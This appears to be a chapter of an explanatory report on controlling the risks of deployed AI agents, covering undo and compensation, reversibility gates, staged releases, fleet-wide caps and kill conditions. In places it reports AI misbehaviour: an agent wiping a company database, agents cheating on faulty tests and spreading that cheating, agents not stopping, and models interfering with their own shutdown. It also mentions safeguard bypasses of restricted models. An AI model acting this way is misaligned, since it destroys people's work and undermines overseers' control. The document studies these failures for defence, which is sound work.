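Restoring an old state can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit in every test. In a database test, the agent created a table, someone then added a row, and undoing the agent's action deleted both. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that only compared those two states would have passed.

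A more careful procedure compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. In the file tests, when the agent's edit and a later edit were in different paragraphs, the procedure removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

An agent with long-term memory creates another problem, because restoring a database does not correct the agent's memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents in *Always-On Agents* and found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving information, with less work on governing or recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability. Restoring the agent's memory without also undoing its actions in the outside world can be just as bad. If the refund agent's memory is restored to a point before a payment, the agent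 may pay the customer again.

### Compensating for what has already happened

When exact restoration is impossible, a system can run compensating steps. Database researchers described this in 1987 as the saga pattern, in which a long task is split into smaller steps, each with its own compensating step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, though the traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees.

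To compensate correctly, the agent has to know which steps took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a server carries out an action but its confirmation never arrives. It used 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, and ran each trial twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation.

Agents completed 83.5 percent of the 2,880 normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in 46.7 percent of the cases they had completed normally. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action, such as a payment, in 53.3 percent of trials. The main models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models had the same gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

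One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise and ignore a repeated request. In the three tasks where the server supported these keys, they prevented every duplicate and the agents always recovered. But across all 12 tasks, agents using keys still caused duplicates in 45.4 percent of trials, because in half of the tasks the server had no protection against duplicates. The retailer should therefore check whether its payment provider supports these keys before letting the agent retry a refund.

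### Detection times repair

The chance of recovering from a harm is the chance of detecting it in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it. An excellent backup therefore helps little if nobody notices the damage before the backup expires, and even perfect detection doesn't help if repair is impossible.

People may have very little time to detect a harmful action. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A person reviewing the agent's work afterwards could not have stepped in in time. Recovery depends on a copy of the data that the agent could not also delete.

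Delaying an action gives people more time to notice a mistake and cancel it. Suppose the retailer holds each refund for 24 hours, during which staff can cancel it at no cost. If staff take 12 hours on average to notice a wrongful refund, and the times follow an exponential distribution, they catch 1 − e^(−24/12), or about 86 percent, of wrongful refunds before the money leaves. With the retailer's original hazard rate of one in a thousand per step, expected losses fall from about $1,430 a day to about $320. A 48-hour hold would catch about 98 percent of wrongful refunds.

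Holding refunds makes honest customers wait too, and it only works if someone checks the refunds before the hold ends. If an attack triggers 1,000 wrongful refunds at once and overwhelms the staff, most of the refunds may go out when the hold ends. A hold therefore also needs either a cap on refunds or a rule that no refund goes out until someone approves it.

### Checking reversibility before an action

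Researchers were working on ways to discourage irreversible actions before language-model agents existed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when its actions put future states out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach a state. The baseline is the situation that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. If an action makes 10 of 1,000 states completely unreachable and leaves the rest as reachable as before, the penalty is 0.01. If it makes 500 unreachable, the penalty is 0.5.

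A simpler penalty for any irreversible change would be the same whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. A penalty that compares the world with its starting state causes a different problem. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt. Relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline avoided both problems, but only in small simulated worlds. It is also a penalty rather than a limit, so the agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for any other irreversible action.

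*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) blocks actions instead. Before a tool call runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, using the current database and a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be undone. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the list writer's confidence that it works. A step that only compensates for the effect scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible action scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

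For example, if the confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the action can go ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks it. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step can overrate long sequences. If three undo steps each worked independently with probability 0.9, all three would work only 73 percent of the time, but the sequence would still score 0.9.

POLAR raised average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. It mostly helped weaker agents handling airline bookings. For the strongest agent tested, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. This may be because refusing an action helps less when the agent was probably right. Kang and colleagues also warn that task scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and that the gains might come from blocking more actions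 rather than from the search for undo steps.

### How many tools are irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can connect to:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. These classifications are drafts that the researchers made with help from AI, and the human check on them was weak. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. He agreed with the draft on 75 tools, chose a less reversible class for 67, and chose a more reversible one for six.

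The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. The disagreement was partly about whether to count every chance that an outsider might notice a change. A deployer should therefore be especially doubtful of any claim in a list that an agent can restore the earlier state exactly.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when a gate based on the classes would have required approval. The gate treats a tool that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Attacks succeeded in 47 of the runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule that requires approval for writes but not for reads would have done so before 18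 of them.

All 11 extra cases come from treating web page visits as a way to leak data, since a web request can carry information to its recipient. When the researchers counted these visits as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18. The result therefore supports watching web requests more than it supports the five classes. Even if the 29 cases were independent and representative, the miss rate could be as high as about 10 percent by the rule of three. The replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the actions.

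The gate requires many approvals. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded would have gone ahead without interruption. At the same rate, the retailer's 1,000 daily sessions would produce about 1,575 requests. If each took a minute to review, staff would spend 26 hours a day on them, and under that much pressure they might start approving requests without reading them.

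### Why irreversible harm needs prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of review or undo can make an irreversible risk acceptable. Their model divides the financial loss in a session into a recoverable part and a catastrophic part. Review and undo can shrink the recoverable part towards zero, but they do not affect the catastrophic part, such as a large payment to an outside account that nobody can reverse. A catastrophe happens with probability p and costs at least θ.

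The limit in Nagaraj and Lee's model applies to the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst sessions. At level τ = 0.99, these are the worst 1 percent. The lower bound follows in three steps:

1. The total loss is never smaller than the catastrophic loss, so its expected shortfall is not smaller either.
2. If p is at least 1 − τ, there are enough catastrophes to fill the whole group of worst sessions, and the expected shortfall is at least θ.
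3. If p is smaller, catastrophes can fill a share p/(1 − τ) of that group. The other sessions lose at least nothing, so the expected shortfall is at least θ × p/(1 − τ).

Together, these give:

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.0059. Out of a million sessions, about 5,900 end in catastrophe, and the worst 1 percent is 10,000 sessions. Catastrophes therefore make up about 59 percent of those 10,000, and the average loss among them is at least about $29,700, which exceeds the $2,500 limit. The expected shortfall in the simulation is higher still, about $148,000, because many catastrophes cost far more than $50,000.

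To meet the limit, the deployer has to prevent the catastrophic action, for example by taking away the agent's permission to perform it or sending large payments through a separate process the agent cannot use. The cheapest acceptable combination of controls in the simulation removes about 99 percent of the catastrophic risk.

The choice of expected shortfall matters because a limit on the 99th percentile of losses could leave out catastrophes altogether if they happened in fewer than 1 percent of sessions. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the 99th percentile without any controls is about $17,000, but the expected shortfall is about $166,000. Adding review and undo brings the 99th percentile below $2,500, but the expected shortfall never falls that low.

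### How far the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is true of a check made after the money has gone, but not when a person must approve the payment first. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q. Review would have to block about 92 percent of these actions to bring $29,700 down to $2,500, and about 98 percent to bring the simulated $148,000 down to the same amount, which is demanding but not impossible.

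The simulation in which review does help suggests how hard this might be. Reviewers there block 90 percent of the harmful actions they see, but they cannot see everything when many actions need checking at once. However much review the deployer adds, about 660 catastrophes remain in every million sessions. By the same formula, the expected shortfall is still at least 0.066 × $50,000, or $3,300. This deployment would meet a separate limit of one catastrophe per thousand sessions, so a busy company could stay within that limit and still have hundreds of irreversible losses a year.

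The numbers are again illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe calibrating them to real deployments as an unsolved problem. Applying the theorem also requires a value for p. If p were below 1 in 2,000, the bound would fall below $2,500 and would no longer prove that prevention is necessary. Under the rule of three, 6,000 independent sessions without a catastrophe would support the claim that p is that low, and the retailer handles that many in six days. But six days without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about p during an attack, especially one that also hides the damage from reviewers.

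A deployer can avoid estimating p by capping the size of the irreversible action, since the expected shortfall can never exceed a cap on losses. If the payment system blocks more than $2,000 from leaving in any session, at least $500 of the limit remains for recoverable losses. The refund agent already has such a cap on money, set at $200 per session. The retailer would need a similar cap on how many customer files the agent can open per session, because no backup can undo a disclosure.

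## Opening access in stages

A cap on refunds or on opened files limits the harm the agent can do in a session or a day. The retailer can also limit how much it uses the agent. Under staged access, the retailer starts with few users, copies, tools or hours and decides whether to go ahead before each increase. If the agent handles only 20 sessions a day, it can lose at most $4,000 a day in refunds, whatever its hazard rate. If it can open only one customer's file per session, it can disclose at most 20 files a day instead of 1,000.

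Deciding after each stage whether to widen access matters as much as limiting access in the early stages. If access widens automatically on fixed dates, a bad result in the first stage does not prevent the second.

### What a pilot is worth

A small first stage limits losses now and lets the deployer learn before more is at stake. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of such learning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will know more about the costs and benefits later, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify developing the area today, because development removes the option of deciding differently. That option has value even to someone who does not mind risk.

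Suppose the retailer thinks the agent has a 90 percent chance of saving $2 per session and a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that loses $10 per session. At 1,000 sessions a day, a sound agent saves $730,000 a year and a flawed one loses $3.65 million. If the retailer launches fully and would find the flaw only at its annual audit, the expected gain is 0.9 × $730,000 − 0.1 × $3,650,000, or $292,000.

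The retailer could instead run 100 sessions a day for 30 days and check every one. The retailer would give up $54,000 in savings if the agent is sound and lose $30,000 if it is flawed, but would then continue only with a sound agent. The expected gain rises to about $605,000.

If the pilot reveals the flaw only half the time, the expected gain falls to about $438,000. The pilot also loses its advantage if a full launch would reveal the flaw just as quickly. Finding it after 30 days at full scale would cost $300,000, and a full launch would have an expected gain of $627,000, slightly more than with the pilot. Staging is most valuable when large losses would build up before anyone noticed them.

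Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply similar reasoning to cars. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough for mass production, but developers of self-driving cars may be unable to show this in advance. Koopman and Wagner argue that deployment can still be tolerable if the expected level of safety is acceptable and the developer can rely on feedback to reduce the remaining uncertainty aggressively. A deployer who does not examine the results of a stage still limits exposure but does not learn from that stage.

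### How fast to widen access

Under the rule of three, 1,000 sessions without a failure support only the claim that the agent fails in at most 0.3 percent of sessions. If its supplier then opens it to 1,000,000 sessions, the record leaves up to 3,000 failures unexcluded. In general, if a stage has n clean sessions and the next is g times as large, the number of failures left unexcluded is:

(3/n) × (g × n) = 3g

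This number does not depend on n. A supplier who doubles sessions from 1,000 to 2,000 faces up to six failures, as does one who doubles them from 500,000 to 1,000,000.

Suppose the supplier starts with 1,000 sessions a week and wants to reach about 1,000,000. Each stage lasts a week, and the supplier relies only on the latest stage, because the agent and its users may have changed since the earlier ones:

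| Growth per stage | Reaches full scale in | Failures a clean stage leaves unexcluded in the next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Week 11 | 6 |
| 10 times | Week 4 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | Week 2 | 3,000 |

By week 11, a supplier that doubles at each stage has handled about 6 million fewer sessions than one that grows tenfold, which at $2 per session means about $12 million in lost savings. In return, a stage that goes wrong contains up to six failures instead of 30. Avoiding those 24 failures is worth the delay only if each would cost about $500,000 or more. Doubling is far too cautious for refunds capped at $200, but it might be reasonable if a failure could disclose a shop's whole customer database.

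A week may also be too short for customers to notice failures. Suppose they take 30 days on average to notice a wrong charge, and the times follow an exponential distribution. By the end of a one-week stage, customers will have noticed only about 11 percent of that week's failures. A thousand sessions with no reported failures then provide only as much evidence as about 108 fully observed sessions, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 percent to 2.8 percent.

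Aviation has long used a form of staging because test flights cannot cover a new aircraft's whole service life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights, while testing before certification might include only about 1,000. It argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. The argument also relies on evidence from development that the software may have no faults.

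Researchers have formalised this for self-driving cars as "confidence bootstrapping", which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises. They calculate a conservative lower bound on the probability that the cars will operate without failure over a limited future period, and tie the size of the deployment to that bound. Safe operation then tightens the bound for the next period.

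### GPT-2 and the problem of published weights

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news, so it published the smallest version in February and three larger ones in May, August and November. When it published the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published a replica of the largest version.

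OpenAI published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of each GPT-2 version it released, so it staged access by holding back the larger versions. Anyone with the weights can copy them, run as many copies as their computers allow and train away the safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer limit the number of users, see what they do or withdraw the model, so staging ends for that model.

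### The restricted releases of 2026

Developers who keep a model's weights on their own servers can decide who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations instead of the public. They included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. The model can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

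After about a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Human experts assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and found that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent were serious.

The stage also showed that flaws could be found faster than they could be fixed. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked for fewer because they could not keep up. This was useful to know before a wider release, which could have let attackers look for the same flaws while most were still unfixed.

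In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. All of them had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic made general release depend on stronger safeguards, which it had not yet developed, rather than on the partners' record (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That was sensible, because the behaviour of vetted defenders provides little evidence about what attackers would do. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, after which restricting its own model would prevent much less harm.

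The cap on users failed on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's environment. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for the contractor and that the group also used information from an earlier leak. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access later that month. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

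Each organisation with access also gives outsiders another possible way in. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 40 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. The probability that the limit fails therefore grows as access widens, and a deployer should expect the real number of users to exceed the approved number at some point.

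OpenAI admitted more people but varied what they could do. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that it would extend its vetting programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security tasks. By May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels:

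| Access level | Who gets it | Writes an attack demonstration for a published flaw | Runs it against a live target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller set of defenders, with stronger verification | Yes | Yes, for authorised testing |

With GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI was mainly expanding permissions in stages, since the model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. This approach lets many people use a model while limiting its riskiest functions to a few, but the developer has to know who is behind each account. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a phishing-resistant login.

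Governments also began to impose stages. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that the government would approve each customer individually. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a government centre tested the model. OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July.

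OpenAI objected to making this process the default because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The objection has some merit, because staging always delays benefits along with harms, and here it also delayed people who would have used the model to reduce the harm.

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, staging access by both user and permissions. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

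Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could not check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic disputed the need for the ban, arguing that the method was narrow. In its later tests, weaker public models could find the same flaws.

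Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more requests that are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Whether or not the suspension was justified, Anthropic could carry it out only because it had not released the models' weights.

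### What early stages cannot show

A stage can miss a harm because the harm is rare. If one session in 100,000 ends in a disaster, 1,000 sessions will contain none about 99 percent of the time. Longer stages help only up to a point. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a supplier needs about 3 million sessions without a disaster, and by then it has largely deployed the system.

Some attackers arrive only once a system is widely used. Suppose a fraudster needs $20,000 worth of work to find a message that fools the refund agent, and can then take $1,000 from each shop before it reacts. The fraudster would lose $10,000 if ten shops used the agent, but make $980,000 if 1,000 did. A perfect record in ten shops therefore provides almost no evidence about this attack, however many sessions they handle. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, the unavoidable part of the risk rises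 as the deployer adds agents if the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents and the cost does not.

Each stage also provides evidence only about how the system behaves with the affordances and permissions it has at that stage. GPT-5.6 took two unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests less than three weeks after its broad release. The test environment had open internet access and no misuse filters. Partners who used the model with fewer affordances could not have seen this behaviour. Adding a tool should therefore count as a new stage, even if the number of users stays the same.

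Good behaviour in an early stage is also weak evidence if the system can tell that people are watching it more closely than they will later. The deployer can make this harder to tell by keeping the same checks at every stage, although checking every session soon becomes too expensive.

### When many copies fail together

Increasing the number of copies is risky because they share a model, so many can go wrong at once. If 256 copies can each pay out at most $10,000 a day, their caps add up to $2.56 million a day. If the copies failed independently, the company could expect to lose far less than this, because only a few would go wrong on the same day.

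Nagaraj and Lee simulate the difference. They calculate how much money per agent would cover recoverable financial losses in 99 percent of cases:

| Deployment | Cover per agent | Cover for all agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | About $39,000 |
| 256 agents on one model | $782 | About $200,000 |

The average loss is only $59 per agent. Independent agents need little more cover than that, because low losses on some offset high losses on others. Agents that share a model need about five times as much.

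In the simulation, which uses illustrative figures, an attack affects 3 percent of sessions on average, or about eight agents in 256 if each runs one session. A common factor influences all the agents, with a correlation of 0.55. If the agents were independent, at least about 15 would be under attack in the worst 1 percent of cases. With the common factor, the formula gives at least about 105. A deployer who measured only the average attack rate would get 3 percent either way.

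### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also fail together because they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the problem, while a cheating agent made its code return the wrong answer the test expected. Across 17 experiments, Vaid counted 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

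When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A pilot with a single agent would have badly underestimated the rate of cheating in a team, even though the model and the rule against cheating stayed the same.

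Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. This may be partly because the record showed them a method that worked, even when it was labeled as forbidden.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

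The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the experiments with teams, because Vaid did not randomly choose which agents would have cheating neighbours after the first round. Some cheating also had another cause, since 14 percent of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, without seeing any cheating. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and nobody knows how often a first agent cheats in ordinary use.

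### Caps and barriers for the whole fleet

Since many copies can fail on the same day, a deployer needs a cap on all of them together. The company with 256 refund agents could route every payment through one service that holds a daily balance of $200,000. The service would deduct each refund from the balance before paying it, and refuse the refund if too little was left. If it deducted the refund afterward, two copies that checked the balance at the same moment could both spend the last $200.

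But a fleet-wide cap creates a new weakness. If honest refunds come to $128,000 a day, an attacker who makes a few copies pay out $72,000 in wrongful refunds can use up the rest of the cap, and some honest customers will have to wait. The company should therefore keep a cap on each copy too. An attacker would need to compromise eight copies to use up the $72,000 if each copy were capped at $10,000, but 72 copies if the cap were $1,000.

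The cap on the number of copies has to include agents that other agents start. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes a mode of GPT-5.6 that can delegate work. If each of ten approved agents can start ten more, the deployer has approved up to 110 agents, and more if those agents can also start others.

Separating agents limits how far a failure can spread. If the company divides its 256 agents into 16 groups that share no records, messages or memory, a bad habit that begins in one group can reach at most 16 agents. Separate networks and passwords are not enough. Nagaraj and Lee show that a compromised agent can also spread harm by persuading others, and that cutting technical connections does not contain the harm if persuasion alone spreads it well enough. In Vaid's experiments, harm could spread to an agent that only read a teammate's code.

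Starting fresh agents for new tasks also helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first problem had an empty record. Vaid found a rate of 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

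None of these barriers protects against a flaw in the model that all the groups use. To keep such a flaw from affecting every agent, the company would have to use different models that don't all share it. Accepted cheats spread among all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested, so mixing those would have helped little, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A deployer therefore has to test which failures two models share, and can rely on the fleet-wide cap where it doesn't know.

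## Stopping the system on conditions set in advance

The refund agent's daily cap ends payments once $10,000 has gone out, but it leaves the agent running. The agent could still change records and open customer files until someone switches it off. A kill condition, which sets in advance when to stop a system, has five parts:

- The signal is what the operator measures, such as the number of large refunds per hour.
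- The threshold is the value of the signal that calls for a stop.
- The decision belongs to a person or a program, which needs the authority to act.
- The means of stopping could be revoking the agent's passwords or shutting down the computer it runs on.
- The state left behind includes half-finished refunds and any other agents still running.

Stops often don't happen. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had classified, and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the missing means were mostly technical for agents and physical systems, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms.

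*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 22 incidents and found 13 in which the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help. In another case, the model tried to stop, but the software around it ignored the attempt. In experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, so the mechanism for stopping a system should not depend on the model's cooperation.

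### How much is lost before the stop

If a system can lose at most r dollars a minute, its loss before a stop has a simple bound:

loss before the stop ≤ r × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

At 1,000 sessions a day and $200 per session, the refund agent can lose about $139 a minute. If staff need 30 minutes to notice a problem, 10 to decide and 5 to revoke the agent's access, it can lose at most $6,250 before they stop it.

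The bound needs a reliable value for r. If an attacker can open all 1,000 sessions within an hour, r rises to $3,333 a minute and the bound to $150,000. A limit on payments per minute would prevent this. The bound also needs a maximum detection time, because losses can continue until someone triggers the stop.

Comparing the three times also shows where to spend money. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the alert took about three days to arrive and stopping the system took less than an hour, so a faster off-switch would have made little difference.

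### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends orders to the exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC, the US markets regulator, reconstructs what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

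A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending orders. The router made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Knight had installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but the trading programme that used it began only on 1 August, so the early stages could not reveal the fault.

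| Part of the kill condition | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Signal | 97 automated e-mails before the market opened, of a kind staff generally did not review, and a position monitor that lagged in heavy trading |
| Threshold | A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, which the monitor did not display |
| Decision | Staff, without guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
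| Means | No procedure for halting the router and no automatic link between the limit and new orders |
| State left behind | About $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them |

The average loss was about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function on those as well. If staff had disconnected the router after five minutes and diagnosed the problem afterwards, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million.

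Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second, before anyone could decide to stop the router. Stopping it did not end the loss, because Knight still held the positions. A deployer should therefore include the cost of cleaning up after a stop in the bound.

The US market-access rule already required a faster kind of limit. Brokers must have controls that "systematically limit the financial exposure" from their access to the market (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests an error. A pre-trade limit checks each order before the broker sends it, so nobody has to notice the problem first.

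The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders, and no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight's reviews had listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. After a loss of nearly $7.5 million in 2011, Knight had fixed only the system involved. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

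### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold stops the system when nothing is wrong, and a high one lets real failures continue. Suppose the retailer counts refunds above $150. A normal hour has four on average, and an attack adds eight more. A program stops the agent for an hour if the count reaches the threshold. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the options are:

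| Stop at | False stops | Chance of missing an attack in its first hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 refunds | 1.2 a day | 9% |
| 10 refunds | 1 every 5 days | 24% |
| 12 refunds | 1 every 6 weeks | 46% |

A false stop costs the retailer about $83, an hour's share of the agent's $2,000 in daily savings. Each hour of an attack costs up to $1,600. If there is one attack a month and it lasts until the program catches it, a threshold of 10 would cost about $87 a day, compared with $161 for a threshold of 8 and $101 for 12. The cheapest threshold would be 8 if attacks happened daily and 12 if they happened once a year.

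Unlike the daily cap, the threshold therefore depends on an estimate of how often attacks occur.

A deployer can test a threshold on recorded runs before using it. *agent-risk* (2026) set one that stopped 13 percent of runs in a pilot, then compared its effect on recorded and live runs. Harm occurred in 555 of 1,200 replayed runs and 554 of 1,200 live ones. This supports using replay to predict the effect of a stopping rule, but it does not measure how much harm the rule prevented. Recorded runs also cannot show how an attacker would respond to the rule.

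### Why fix the condition beforehand, and why people override it

During an incident, the people in charge are short of time and often have a reason to keep the system running. The downside of stopping is immediate and visible, while the harm it prevents may never be seen. If a stopping condition has been agreed in advance, they don't have to decide how much evidence justifies stopping while money is being lost.

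People override such conditions partly because most alarms may be false. With one attack a month and a threshold of 10, the retailer would have about six false stops for every real one, so an employee who cancelled every stop would be right about six times out of seven. But a needless stop costs $83 and another hour of attack costs $1,600, so stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 5 percent. Here it is about 15 percent, so routinely cancelling stops would cost the retailer more than it saved.

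Changing the threshold can have the same effect as ignoring it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports that some firms set unreasonable pre-trade limits. Some also lacked adequate procedures for approving changes to limits during the day and for reversing temporary ones. An override should therefore need approval from someone who does not benefit from keeping the system running, and should expire automatically.

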